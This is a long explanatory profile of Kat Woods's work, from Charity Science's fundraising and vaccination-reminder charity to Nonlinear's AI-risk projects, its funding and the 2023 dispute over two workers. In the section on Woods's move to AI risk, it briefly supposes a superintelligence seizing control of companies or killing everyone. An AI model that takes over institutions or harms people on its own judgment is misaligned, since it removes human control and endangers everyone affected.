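# Kat Woods: from Charity Science and Charity Entrepreneurship to Nonlinear

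## Charity Science and the start of Charity Entrepreneurship

Kat Woods is a founder of nonprofits in the effective altruism movement. From about 2013, Woods, then known as Katherine Savoie, raised money for global health charities and later helped start one that texted vaccination reminders to parents in India. In 2021, Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. Woods now argues, mostly online, that AI development should slow down.

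Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare broad problems, which they call cause areas, before they pick a project. These include global health, animal welfare, and existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. People who put existential risk first often hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Much of the debate happens publicly on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where readers vote posts up or down.

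Joey Savoie, who co-founded Woods's first charities, told an EA conference in London that quantified measurement helps set the movement apart. The main organization doing this in global health is GiveWell, a US charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does and directs grants accordingly. In the same talk, Savoie (2018) noted that a place on GiveWell's short list of top charities often brings a charity tens of millions of dollars. Woods and Savoie focused most of their work in these years on that list, first directing donors to the charities on it and later trying to get another charity added.

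### From raising money to founding charities

Their first organisation, Charity Science, began by raising money for other charities. They reasoned that highly effective charities already existed, so it would be useful to get them more money. GiveWell noted in a 2014 blog post that the team encouraged people to ask for donations in place of birthday and Christmas presents. The team drew up 25 fundraising ideas, ran small trials of eight and kept three: online advertising, supporters fundraising among their friends, and gifts in wills.

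In its appeal for 2015 funds, *Donate to keep Charity Science running*, the organisation asked for only 35,000 Canadian dollars, which it said was enough to pay three to four full-time staff. It reported moving over $150,000 to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2014, or $9 for every $1 spent. That ratio depends on a judgement about what the donors would otherwise have done with their money. In a history of the group, Charity Entrepreneurship (2021), which grew out of it, put the eventual total moved at almost $400,000.

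By then the founders had come to think that a new charity could do more than a fundraiser. *Why charity entrepreneurship?* (Greig, Savoie and Savoie), which Woods wrote with two co-authors, argued that researchers had already tested many cheap health programmes in randomised trials, but that hardly anyone was starting charities based on the results. The three thought most charity founders began with an exciting idea or a pet theory. GiveWell had published a list of programmes that it wanted to fund but could find no suitable charity to run. They also worried that the existing top charities might run out of ways to spend more money, as GiveWell had judged in 2013 of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. They thought they were well suited to starting a charity, partly because they had low living costs and were willing to drop projects that seemed not to work.

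The weak point in the argument is the inference that a programme is an easy win because few charities run it. A gap on GiveWell's list might mean that nobody had tried the programme, or that it is hard to run.

### Six months of research

The team gave itself six months to pick a charity to start, and called the project Charity Entrepreneurship. Its members were Woods, Savoie, Kieran Greig, Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford, all senior staff of the fundraising operation. By late January 2016 they were in India, where early on they toured a large slum in New Delhi. The team blogged as it went. It had missed its first deadline by mid-March, and on 1 April it published a list of lessons, starting with the observation that everything takes longer.

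Hurford described the method in *Using a Spreadsheet to Make Good Decisions*, and Nonlinear later reused it for AI risk. You fix a goal, list many options, and choose and weight criteria. You score every option quickly by intuition, do shallow research and score again, then research the top options in depth and repeat until you are confident enough to stop. The goal here was a charity that would save lives at a cost comparable to that of GiveWell's top charities.

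The team spent a full month on the criteria. It gave strong weight to cost-effectiveness, flexibility and scalability, moderate weight to the strength of the evidence, ease of measurement and indirect effects, and weak weight to logistics. It scored thirty kinds of programme in a spreadsheet and kept the eight that scored 7 or higher. After more research and conversations with experts, it narrowed those to five: text reminders for vaccination, tobacco taxes, fortifying food with iron and folic acid, conditional cash payments, and a poverty research organisation. Hurford wished they had talked to the experts sooner.

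An example with dollar figures shows most clearly how far such a ranking can be trusted. *Using a Spreadsheet to Make Good Decisions* includes Hurford's own choice among five condos. Each condo's yearly total was the rent, plus a cautious guess at its rise in value, plus bonuses for features Hurford liked, minus mortgage and fees.

- Condo A: $17,400 + $2,864 + $2,000 − $7,452 − $5,244 = $9,568
- Condo D: $19,200 + $2,500 + $4,100 − $8,100 − $8,400 = $9,300

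Hurford bought A, which came out $268 ahead of D. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on a made-up value for liking the size of the kitchen. A's $2,000 of bonuses must include the full $1,000 that Hurford allowed for this, since a dishwasher and a balcony were worth only $500 each and a parking space would have added $3,600. If Hurford had valued the kitchen $300 lower, D would have won.

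The numbers in the charity comparison were similarly rough. Charity Entrepreneurship's *SMS Reminders for Immunizations*, a 2016 profile of the winning idea, rated it "High" for cost-effectiveness, evidence, ease of testing, flexibility and logistics, and "Medium" only for scalability. Iron and folic acid fortification also got "High" for cost-effectiveness, at an estimated $70 per year of healthy life gained, but Charity Entrepreneurship rated its evidence "Medium", and the plan depended on lobbying governments to make fortification compulsory. Reminders looked easier to start and much easier to test, because researchers could randomly assign individual parents to get texts or not.

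In the profile's cost estimate, a text costs between $0.001 and $0.06, so three texts per vaccination cost $0.003 to $0.18. If 4% of the parents then get their child a vaccination the child would otherwise have missed, each extra vaccination costs $0.075 to $4.50. That is very cheap, but it leaves out the cost of finding the parents and getting their phone numbers, which the team admitted was "much less clear".

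The profile also noted that some of the main studies checked children only a few weeks after a vaccination was due, while the typical delay in poorer countries was about six weeks. Part of the measured gain may therefore have come from children who would have been vaccinated anyway, only later. The profile listed several organisations already texting parents in India, including one with over 700,000 users, many of them middle-class. These services left a narrower gap in the market than the founders' general argument had suggested.

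### Charity Science Health

In *Charity Science*, Davis (2016) announced the new charity on the EA Forum that August. Charity Science Health collected the phone numbers of pregnant women and parents of infants, worked out each child's vaccination schedule from the date of birth, and texted a reminder a week before each vaccination and another the day before. The reminders covered the vaccines in India's national programme, including those for tuberculosis, polio and measles.

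GiveWell backed the charity almost immediately. GiveWell's *Charity Science* (2016) explains a $200,000 grant from the foundation Good Ventures, which together with $50,000 already raised covered the first year. GiveWell liked the team's transparency and noted its limited experience. When GiveWell made its decision, the charity estimated its cost per life saved at about $2,000, while GiveWell estimated it at between $5,000 and $10,000. By the time GiveWell published its reasons, the charity had increased its estimate to around $4,500.

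GiveWell was less convinced by the evidence than the founders, who had rated it "High". GiveWell's *SMS Reminders for Vaccination* (2017) reviewed six randomised trials, five in sub-Saharan Africa and one in Guatemala. In four of them, vaccination rates at the third infant visit rose by 8.7 to 20 percentage points. Texts made no difference in rural Kenya, where nearly all children in the comparison group got those early vaccines anyway, and the small gains in Guatemala could have been due to chance. Most of the trials had recruited parents who were already in touch with a clinic. GiveWell called this "some limited evidence" and doubted that it applied to India.

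The charity's main difficulty was getting phone numbers. It considered buying lists, placing staff in hospitals, and working with other nonprofits, survey firms or state governments. GiveWell's *Charity Science Health* (2017), which also recorded a second grant of $357,543, reported that after a year the charity was still looking for a cheap way to collect numbers. The charity aimed to have about 100,000 by the end of July 2018. The shortage also delayed the randomised trial that GiveWell wanted before it would consider the charity for its list, because the trial needed at least 50,000 numbers to detect an effect of 3 to 5 percentage points.

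By early 2019 only five hospitals had agreed to take part, and the charity relied mainly on door-to-door surveyors. According to GiveWell's *Conversations with Charity Science Health, March 6 and 11, 2019* (2019), phone checks confirmed about 70% of entries as valid even in the best batches of this data, and found about 12% to be wrong, with the rest uncertain. Each valid entry cost $0.60 to $0.70, up from the $0.25 to $0.50 the charity had expected. Using the 4% from the 2016 calculation, enrolment alone adds $15 to $17.50 for each child who gets a vaccination because of the texts. The team had left out this cost, which was several times larger than the one it had calculated, and had given logistics the least weight of its criteria.

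GiveWell stopped its support in May 2019. GiveWell (2019) explained that taking the charity through a trial would be expensive, and that a comparable effort with another charity, New Incentives, was going to cost more than $10 million. GiveWell's last published estimate made the reminders about seven times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash, compared with 2.5 times on the 2017 grant page. But its existing top charities could still use large sums about as cost-effectively, and it considered its model of the reminders underdeveloped. It also saw no "standout operational success" and noted that the charity had several times described itself as nearly ready for a trial. It added that the two founders, whose qualities had been part of the case for the earlier grants, had moved on to another project. A final $214,425 from the Open Philanthropy Project, on GiveWell's recommendation, was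 meant to keep the charity going until May 2020 while it looked for other funders. The three grants together come to about $772,000.

This outcome was unsurprising given the odds the founders had used. GiveWell had twice estimated a 15% chance that the charity would reach top-charity status by the end of 2019. Hurford used the same figure in a model of the value of founding a charity. He counted the other 85% as total failure and still estimated a value per staff member equal to $400,000 in donations. Savoie described both that estimate and a more pessimistic internal one of $200,000 as quite conservative. The actual result fell between the model's two outcomes, since the charity did not make GiveWell's list but had a working programme that another charity wanted.

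That charity was Suvita, which also promotes childhood vaccination in India. The two merged in April 2020 under Suvita's name and continued the texting. GiveWell returned to the idea in 2021 and, after revising the relative values it places on different outcomes, judged reminders to be within the range it would fund. GiveWell's *Suvita* (2023) describes a grant large enough to roughly triple the merged charity's annual budget, and GiveWell's *Notify Health* (2025) explains a $160,000 grant to a different group sending reminders in Nigeria. The founders' idea seems to have been better than their own charity's record would suggest.

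### How many people the reminders helped

The published figures for Charity Science Health differ by a factor of 25, mostly because they count different things. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity Science Health*, a profile of the charity, states that 250,000 caregivers in seven Indian states were sent reminders up to 2020. The 2021 history states that the charity helped "over 10,000 people" and that Suvita was working with over 200,000 caregivers after the merger. Woods's own figure is more than 200,000 children vaccinated.

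Woods's number is about the size of the caregiver counts. It is plausible as a count of children whose parents got texts, but it can't be right as a count of vaccinations that the texts caused. Many of those children probably did get their vaccines, but some would have got them without the texts. In the most favourable trial GiveWell reviewed, in urban Zimbabwe, 95% of children whose parents got texts had the third round of vaccines, against 75% of the others, so the texts accounted for 20 children in every 100. At that rate, texting 250,000 caregivers would lead to 50,000 extra children being vaccinated, or 10,000 using the founders' own figure of 4%. To reach 200,000, the texts would have had to change the outcome for 80 families in every 100, even though some of the phone numbers were wrong.

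The 4% calculation gives exactly the 10,000 in the incubator's history. The figure may come from that calculation, or it may be an early enrolment count that nobody updated. Charity Entrepreneurship doesn't explain how it got the number. The true effect is unknown because the charity never ran its trial.

### Who founded Charity Entrepreneurship

Woods is also called a co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship, and whether the title fits depends on which Charity Entrepreneurship it refers to. The name first belonged to the 2016 research project, and Woods was on that team from the start. After Charity Science Health launched, most of the team moved there and the project slowed down. Charity Entrepreneurship (2017) still described the project as part of the Charity Science team's work, with four good ideas left over and nobody free to pursue them.

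An aspiring founder from outside the team then read the published research and asked to work on iron fortification as a department of Charity Science. Savoie urged a separate organisation instead, and the Charity Science Health team provided a $30,000 seed grant and an hour of mentoring a week. The new charity, Fortify Health, adds iron to flour to fight anaemia. By 2021 the incubator estimated that it had a 25% chance of becoming a GiveWell top charity. Achieving this much with a small grant and some advice suggested that the team might do more good by helping other people found charities than by founding another itself.

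Savoie acted on that with a new partner, the researcher Karolina Sarek. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's own history, the two launched it as a full organisation while Woods "continued to lead" Charity Science Health. Charity Entrepreneurship is a charity incubator that researches ideas, then trains, matches and funds people to carry them out. The acknowledgements in its *How to Launch a High Impact Nonprofit* fit this version, crediting Sarek with co-founding the organisation and thanking Woods for written contributions.

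However, GiveWell wrote in 2019 that both Savoies were focused on Charity Entrepreneurship and no longer directly involved in running the health charity. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different months. Charity Science Health had a new chief executive by March 2019, so Woods could have led it through the incubator's launch and joined the incubator afterwards. On this evidence, Woods co-founded the project that gave the incubator its name and method, while Savoie and Sarek founded the incubator itself.

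Charity Entrepreneurship ran its first formal programme in 2019, which produced Suvita among other charities, and had started thirteen charities by early 2021. The organisation now calls itself Ambitious Impact and keeps the old name for its incubation programme. According to *Introducing our newest recommended ideas*, the programme had four new charity ideas ready for its September 2026 intake.

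## The move to AI risk and the work of Nonlinear

Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Comfort Languages and Nuanced Thinking* (October 2020) still introduced Woods as a co-founder of Charity Entrepreneurship. In March 2021 Woods announced Nonlinear, a new organisation working on AI risk, a field Woods had once advised others to avoid.

### Why Woods changed cause

Woods explained the move most clearly in a 2023 interview on the Sentientism podcast, *An Aligned AGI would end factory farming*. (AGI is AI that is about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and an aligned AGI has the goals people want it to have.) Woods recalled being "super-sceptical" about AI and trying to persuade people at EA conferences not to work on its safety. Woods changed position after seeing computers improve at so many different tasks and realising that very powerful AI could arrive much sooner than expected.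 Woods argued that the probability didn't have to be high, because everyone's life was at stake.

The other reason was animal rights, which Woods had worked on a lot over the previous ten years and still felt closest to. Woods's "biggest motivation" for working on AI safety was that it might be the best way to help with factory farming and every other problem. A superintelligence with good values could, for instance, take over the companies that run factory farms and order them to stop. One with bad values could kill everyone, animals included, or trap people and animals in endless suffering, which Woods considered much worse than extinction.

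The interviewer raised the worry that an AI with human values might not care about pigs, since most humans eat them. Woods thought that most people do care about animals, and that many who seem not to are wrong about the facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts that most animals are sentient, but Woods expected an AI with Yudkowsky's values to correct that mistake. In the same conversation, Woods also gave factory farming as an example of how badly human goals can turn out, and said that the people who run the farms are probably mostly good. If that is right, decent values have not been enough to prevent factory farming so far, and Woods's hope depends on an AI being better informed and more consistent than humans are.

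The date of Woods's move to AI risk is uncertain, but it was probably around 2020. In August 2022, Woods looked back on ten years in effective altruism and counted eight spent on causes that help people and animals alive now. Much of the evidence Woods cited in 2023, such as ChatGPT and the public warnings from founders of the field, appeared after Nonlinear had started, so it can't have prompted the move. Woods did not say in either account which argument or forecast was decisive.

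The main lesson Woods drew in that August reflection was to hold beliefs with much more uncertainty. Every time Woods had felt sure of the best way to do good, doubt had followed from a new argument, a disappointing study, or the discovery that being among like-minded friends had kept Woods from encountering certain ideas. Woods mentioned research showing that global health programmes often gave different results when tested again. These doubts explain Woods's willingness to switch causes better than they explain the choice of AI. Work on vaccination or malaria, as Woods noted, eventually provides feedback that shows if you were wrong, and work on preventing extinction provides far less of it.

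### The launch in March 2021

Woods announced the Nonlinear Fund on the EA Forum on 18 March 2021 in *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*. The fund planned to research ways of making AI safer, pick the most promising, and then fund them or start them in-house. The research would follow Charity Entrepreneurship's spreadsheet method, with a stage in which analysts tried to "destroy" each idea by looking for evidence against it.

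The co-founder, Emerson Spartz, had previously started Dose, a digital media company with $35 million in funding, and Forbes had called Spartz the "King of Viral Media". According to *EA needs a hiring agency* (2022), a later Nonlinear post, Spartz founded the top Harry Potter website at 12 and later built sites with a monthly audience rivalling that of the New York Times. Spartz worked on Nonlinear part-time while also investing in start-ups. A single donor, whom Woods did not name, was paying for everything. Five advisers were to check the work for dangers: Jonas Vollmer, Alex Zhu, David Moss, the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

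Much of the announcement was about requests for proposals, or RFPs. Woods asked readers to imagine working at a large foundation and having an excellent idea for making AI safer. An ordinary grantmaker looks for an organisation already carrying out the idea and gives it money to grow. If there isn't one, or the only team seems likely to do a poor job, the grantmaker has no suitable team to fund. With an RFP, the foundation describes the project and offers, in Woods's example, up to $200,000 to the right team. Applicants send a plan, a budget and reasons to trust them. The foundation interviews the best applicants and picks a winner, then checks on progress perhaps once a month or once a year. Woods also expected the offer to spread the idea by showing people that money was available for it.

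A request for proposals (RFP) can address the lack of an existing project, but it does less about a lack of capable people, which might be why nobody had started the project. The funder also has to be able to tell a good proposal from a bad one, and the first objection was about that ability.

A commenter pointed out that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research, and asked how they would judge projects in the field. Woods replied that Nonlinear would stick to non-technical work for now. Woods was also studying machine learning, mainly to communicate better with experts, and assembling a board of technical advisers. Asked for an example of a non-technical project, Woods suggested an organisation that would find personal assistants for top AI safety researchers. This only partly addressed the concern, because deciding which researchers to help still requires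 some understanding of their work. Another commenter proposed that Nonlinear let established AI organisations choose the projects and do the "grunt work" itself. Woods said this was already part of the plan, and that one of the first steps would be to ask those organisations what they wanted done.

Another objection was that a careless newcomer could damage the reputations of other people working on AI risk by seeming naive or slapdash. The commenter also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning groups can each launch a risky project and nine decide against it, the tenth can still go ahead, so one overly optimistic group is enough for the project to happen. Woods said that she literally lost sleep over the danger of doing harm. The previous year, she had dropped a project because several experts were worried about it, despite finding their reasons unconvincing. Deferring to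 experts is a sensible response to the curse, but it works only if founders keep asking for advice and the advisers voice their concerns.

### The Library, the hiring agency and EA Houses

The organisation soon dropped "Fund" from its name because it wanted to run projects as well as pay for them. Its focus shifted between AI safety and existential risk in general. Most of what it launched was for people already in the movement.

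Woods announced the Nonlinear Library on 19 October 2021. It used text-to-speech software to turn popular posts from the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (a site for technical AI safety research) into a podcast. At first, a post needed 25 upvotes on the EA Forum or 30 on LessWrong to be included. Each episode cost about $1, compared with at least $30 with a human reader.

Woods used invented numbers to make the case for audio versions of reports. In her example, a report does $1,000 of good for each relevant person who reads it, and 100 of them do. If another 100 listen to it on the way to work, the total rises from $100,000 to $200,000 at almost no cost. The total doubles only if those listeners would not have read the report anyway.

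The Library converted posts without asking their authors, who could fill in a form to opt out. Some forum users objected that this broke copyright law, and one wanted to check any podcast before being associated with it. Woods answered that asking everyone wasn't feasible and that fewer than 0.01% of people would mind. The author who wanted to check replied that the forum had fewer than 10,000 authors, so even one unhappy author exceeded that figure. Others loved the service, and one wrote after three months that it had replaced nearly all their "more vapid listening".

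The EA Forum feed of The Nonlinear Library has 2,558 episodes. At Woods's prices, they cost roughly $2,600 to make, while human readers would have cost at least $76,000. It is unclear whether Nonlinear still adds to the feed.

The hiring agency grew out of the personal-assistant idea from the launch. On 17 January 2022 Woods advertised for someone to found a recruitment agency for organisations working on the long-term future. Nonlinear offered seed funding of $30,000 to $150,000, depending on the founder's experience and needs, plus one to six months of training from Woods and Spartz. In *EA needs a hiring agency*, Woods reasoned that if an assistant makes a researcher 10% more productive, giving assistants to the ten best researchers is equivalent to adding an eleventh. The example is, as Woods said, "extremely oversimplified", because the 10% is an assumption and the ten assistants might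 have done something else useful.

The team had at least looked for competitors, a step that also mattered in the vaccination project. One existing service hired assistants only for a few academic institutes, another supplied only remote assistants, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours had given up recruiting. Nonlinear found three people to incubate, and Woods later added a note to the advertisement saying that the agency existed. The agency doesn't seem to have lasted. A more recent commenter, who was thinking of starting something similar, wrote that "nothing stuck" and asked Woods what had gone wrong.

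EA Houses was simpler and has lasted longer. In *EA Houses*, Woods (2022) presented it that April as a kind of Airbnb for effective altruists, a public spreadsheet where people with spare rooms could offer them free or cheaply to people who needed somewhere to work on a project. Someone who couldn't afford a $50,000 grant might still be able to house a person rent-free. Jonas Vollmer, one of the original advisers, asked whether Nonlinear had any way to remove hosts or guests known for unwanted sexual advances. Spartz replied that it did "light touch curation" and would welcome warnings.

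By January 2024 Woods had heard from a few people who used the list a lot, but did not know how many stays it had led to. Woods didn't think that was worth measuring, since the list cost almost nothing to keep up. This was a big change from Charity Science Health, where measuring the effect was part of the reason for choosing the project. Not measuring is defensible for a spreadsheet, though it leaves only anecdotes as evidence. The anecdotes are good. In September 2025 a London host said "a bunch of people" had stayed over the years, and in October another host was still enjoying it but complained that the review button didn't work.

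### Prizes and grants

Nonlinear also tried several ways of giving money away. *Nonlinear*, the EA Forum's page of posts about the organisation, includes a November 2021 offer from Spartz of $1,000 for a good idea for a bounty related to existential risk. In 2022 this approach became Superlinear, a website where people could suggest prizes, compete for them or add to the prize money. Drew Spartz describes himself as its founder. In *Perhaps the highest leverage meta-skill*, Woods used Superlinear and the Library as examples of what hiring makes possible, writing that she had built them despite not knowing how to code, though she put "I've" in quotation marks.

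Superlinear advertised a $500,000 prize fund. Part of the plan was to give ten or more people up to $50,000 each to spend on their own prize ideas. Its best-documented competition, the Truman Prize, had $100,000 in total and offered $5,000 to $10,000 each to people who had let someone else take the credit because the work would do more good that way. These achievements were often confidential, so a committee member would choose two trusted people to help check each one. The three could then announce an award without naming the winner or the work, which protects the winner but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the money was well spent.

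In August 2022 Woods was also preparing a support fund for longtermists, to pay for things that would help them get more done but that they might not be able to afford, such as therapy or a dishwasher. Woods and a former partner had once shared a single towel to save money for charity, but by 2022 Woods had come to think that saving time was often worth more than saving money. It is unclear how much the fund paid out. The last sign of anything similar is a March 2024 call for applications, filed under Nonlinear on the EA Forum, which offered money for the personal and professional development of people in AI safety.

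Nonlinear set up its emergency fund after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The collapse also brought down the Future Fund, a large donor to longtermist projects that got its money from FTX. Many people had been counting on its grants. On 13 November, in *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, Woods offered Future Fund grantees up to $10,000 each to tide them over, with an application form that took less than ten minutes. Nonlinear had received Future Fund money and had not decided whether spending it was ethical or legal, so it promised to use other sources. The scheme has since closed. The comments under the announcement include early public complaints about how Nonlinear treated its workers.

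The Nonlinear Network was meant to attract money from outside donors. Woods described it as a place where donors could browse AI safety projects that needed funding, read experts' opinions of them and sort them by votes. Nonlinear's original plan at launch was to choose projects itself and advertise for people to run them. The Network partly reversed this by letting people bring their own projects, which Nonlinear helped donors compare. It is unclear whether the Network or Superlinear was still operating in 2025–26.

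### Funding and legal status

Nonlinear's largest known grant was $599,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the first half of 2022. The fund's advisers and donors estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and software helps turn those estimates into grants. Nonlinear got nearly half as much as Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory doing technical research, to which Tallinn gave $1,274,000 in the same round. The Future Fund gave Nonlinear another $250,000.

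The EA Forum page lists these two amounts as of December 2023, but an earlier version already had them in July 2022, so they reflect one good half-year of funding. Nonlinear had other money too. In November 2022 Woods wrote that Emerson Spartz had provided less than 10% of Nonlinear's funds, while Drew Spartz wrote that Emerson was giving a six-figure sum every year. If Emerson gave $100,000 once, the total must have been over $1 million, and if he gave it twice, over $2 million. The two large grants come to $849,000, so private donors must have supplied a good part of the rest.

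Nonlinear first planned to operate through Spartz Philanthropies, an inactive charity that Emerson Spartz had set up in 2018. In 2021 the US tax authority, the IRS, revoked the charity's tax exemption because it had not filed returns for three years in a row. Nonlinear said that it had filed for an extension, which the IRS had missed, and that it was appealing. While it waited, another nonprofit, Rethink Charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations on its behalf because it had no tax exemption of its own. The appeal took so long that the team set up a new company, Nonlinear Inc, in Indiana in 2022. Granted AI's *Nonlinear Inc* gives 2023 as the year the IRS recognised it as a charity.

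The first tax return, which Siviq reproduces, shows $644,315 in contributions for 2022 and no paid staff. The company gave away $53,685, almost all of it in Europe, including $10,677 to four individuals. Some of that may have been emergency funding. Its three directors were Emerson Spartz, Andrew Spartz (presumably the Drew who ran Superlinear) and their father, Thomas, and the return lists none of them as independent. Woods was not a director or officer in 2022 or 2024, although that is little indication of how much work Woods was doing.

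Grantable's *Nonlinear Inc* has the figures for the next two years:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Grants paid | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $611,319 | $60,072 | $53,560 | $551,247 |
| 2023 | $731,646 | $373,980 | $34,410 | $913,852 |
| 2024 | $64,578 | $217,375 | $6,140 | $757,334 |

Nonlinear Inc has been a very small grantmaker in its own right. Its grants for all three years add up to about $94,000, less than half of the $200,000 that Woods had used as an example of a single RFP and far less than the $500,000 that Superlinear advertised. This doesn't prove that Nonlinear failed to pay the prizes, because some money may have gone through Rethink Charity or directly from donors, and the company may have recorded prizes as another kind of expense.

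The company took in about $1.4 million from 2022 to 2024 and still had more than half that amount at the end of 2024, enough for about three and a half years at that year's rate of spending. By then it was receiving little new money, and almost half of its 2024 revenue was investment income. Andrew Spartz worked full-time as president for $30,000, Emerson worked five hours a week, and the only grant went to Niagara University in New York. According to Grantable, the IRS received the returns for all three years on 13 May 2025, so those for 2022 and 2023 were either late or corrected versions.

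## The dispute over Nonlinear's treatment of two workers

Nonlinear Inc's tax return for 2022 shows no paid staff, yet two people lived and worked with the founders for part of that year. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, published their complaints on 7 September 2023 in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. He called them Alice and Chloe, and both sides have used those names since. Pace had begun asking questions that March, when Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit a shared office he managed and two people warned him about them.

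Less than fifteen hours after Pace's post, Woods answered one of its claims in *A quick update from Nonlinear* (2023), as a sample of the evidence to come. Pace had reported Alice's account that she was stuck in a house in Puerto Rico, nobody would go out to get vegan food, and she barely ate for two days. Woods published chat messages in which she offered to cook vegan food already in the house, and Alice mentioned mashed potatoes Woods had bought her. Several readers thought the messages supported Alice. She had asked repeatedly for a particular burger, and after about two and a half hours the founders had found a side salad. The messages contradict the claim that nobody fetched food, but they don't show whether the founders looked after her properly.

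Woods's full answer, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, followed on 12 December. With its appendix it is as long as a novel.

### Living and working with the founders

The group moved to a new rented house once or twice a month. According to Pace, the founders refused requests for separate lodging and advised the workers not to spend time with "low value people", which the workers said included their families and anyone local. Nonlinear replied that Alice had spent two of her four working months living or working elsewhere, and that Chloe had written a policy encouraging staff to invite friends and family.

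If Nonlinear is right about those two months, Pace was wrong to say flatly that the workers couldn't live apart from the founders. But time away doesn't show that they could have had their own place while travelling with the group. Nonlinear partly confirmed the other point, recalling that when Alice asked how to have more impact, the founders suggested she spend less time with "random bartenders" and more with the senior EAs Woods had introduced her to.

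Both sides agree that Chloe drove in Puerto Rico without a licence. Pace said she did so almost daily for a month or two. Nonlinear said she was keen to learn, sometimes drove for fun, and could have taken Ubers at its expense. It also said she risked only a $50 fine, though in Pace's summary of an earlier call the founders gave a range of $25 to $500. Pace was worried that she might have hurt herself or someone else, and the size of the fine has no bearing on that risk.

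The workers also told Pace that they did all the cleaning and tidying. Nonlinear answered that it had hired Chloe as an assistant so that the founders could spend more time on AI safety, and that recordings of her interviews show she knew this. It also said that assistant work took about 10% of her hours, according to her own time records, and that it set aside another 25% for professional development. This is a reasonable answer for Chloe, but a weaker one for Alice, who had come to build a project and said she had to do chores too.

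The claim that Woods had asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border troubled readers most. Nonlinear called this false and said the request was for legal medicine from a pharmacy. In Pace's summary of the call, the founders describe a request that included recreational drugs, which they dropped when they learned that a prescription was necessary. Woods says the summary got important things wrong. Both sides accept that Woods asked Alice to bring something back but still disagree about what it was.

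Some of the trouble arose because Alice's position was never settled. Pace found that Woods had regarded her as an employee since the end of February 2022, while Emerson Spartz saw her as a friend who was travelling and collaborating with them, and considered her $1,000 a month a gift. Alice expected to control the money raised for her project, and quit after Woods told her it would stay in Nonlinear's account. Nonlinear said it had put in writing that she was the project's manager, and that it had never sent her a grant agreement for the roughly $240,000 involved.

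### What Nonlinear paid them

Chloe answered an advertisement in autumn 2021. The only detail about pay in archived copies from that October to December is that it would depend on "role fit and employee needs", and travel is the first benefit listed. Another version, which offers $60,000 to $100,000 a year, was probably an advertisement for her replacement, because it dates from July 2022, the month she left. It looked like proof that Nonlinear had misled her until a commenter noticed the date.

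In Chloe's interview, which Nonlinear recorded, Woods described a package "about equivalent of being paid like 70k a year" in housing, food, travel and fun, and $1,000 a month on top of that. One critic took this to mean $70,000 in benefits plus $12,000 in cash, or $82,000. Woods meant a total of about $70,000, including $58,000 in benefits. Chloe remembered the figure as $75,000.

The written contract covered the stipend and expenses and did not promise to make up any shortfall. Pace wrote that Chloe's salary was "verbally agreed", which Nonlinear treated as a false claim that nothing was in writing. Both can be right, because the annual figure came from a conversation and was not in the contract. However, Nonlinear itself says it sent Chloe the contract six days after she started, so the contract can't show what she understood when she took the job. A message she sent before joining is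 better evidence for Nonlinear. In it, she wrote that Woods had said everything would be covered, though she didn't say what "everything" included.

Pace reported that Alice received about $8,000 in cash over roughly eight months with Nonlinear, made up of $1,000 a month for two months and some $6,000 after she quit. *Nonlinear's Evidence* puts her pay at $72,000 a year, a rate she chose herself after asking for cash instead of the package. Nonlinear seems to have reached that figure by multiplying one month's pay of $6,000 by twelve. It then added $36,000 a year that it said Alice made from her own business, which wasn't pay from Nonlinear, to reach $108,000.

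The value of the package led to the longest argument. A critic had complained that the job made a recent graduate spend over 80% of her "income" on travel. Woods replied with what Nonlinear had spent on Alice before she switched to cash, a total of $17,174:

- Flights: $800 + $190 = $990
- Flights as a share of the total: $990 ÷ $17,174 = 5.8%, or about 6%
- Flights and rented lodging together: 68%, or roughly $11,700

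Woods left out a flight from the Bahamas to London because Alice was on a cash salary by then. She said she didn't know where the 80% came from. That figure may be the in-kind share of Chloe's package, since $58,000 is 83% of $70,000.

Critics objected to the 6% because, when people live in short-term rentals because their employer keeps moving, their lodging is a travel expense. Woods answered that neither worker had a home elsewhere, so the rentals were their housing. By the critics' method, she said, she had paid no rent for four years. Her answer is fair as bookkeeping, but it doesn't address the critics' main point, which was about choice. The founders picked the places and the houses, and a dollar an employer spends on a house it likes is usually worth less to a worker than a dollar in wages. A commenter also asked why the total included bills that, according to Nonlinear's appendix,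 Spartz had been "generously covering" without any agreement to do so.

Woods compared the job to a scholarship with room and board, which nobody calls financial control. Another commenter had once washed dishes for about $200 a week at a camp where guests paid $800, and didn't feel exploited. The total expenses matter a good deal if the $70,000 figure persuaded Chloe to take the job, but hardly matter if she knowingly agreed to a stipend plus expenses and Nonlinear covered them. The recorded interview somewhat supports both readings.

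Pace quoted an anonymous warning that Nonlinear had withheld agreed pay, but he did not make that accusation himself and said he didn't think it was entirely accurate.

### The fear of retaliation

Pace considered it unacceptable that both workers were afraid to talk about their experience. He based this on messages Woods sent Alice after she left, and on stories Emerson Spartz liked to tell about crushing business opponents. One person told Pace that Spartz had talked of hiring someone to stalk an opponent. Spartz denied this and said he was probably describing what other people might do. Nonlinear pointed out that Alice and Chloe had been criticising it around the movement for a year and a half, and that it had not retaliated.

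Both sides largely agree on the gist of the main message. Nonlinear itself paraphrased it as saying that if Alice kept attacking Woods, Woods would have to tell the truth about what Alice had done, which would end Alice's career. Nonlinear argued that anyone may correct damaging falsehoods, and that a warning is kinder than going public without one. It also said that when Alice left, it had offered her rooms with friends on condition that she didn't tell them lies about the founders. Pace saw this condition as using basic help to keep her quiet.

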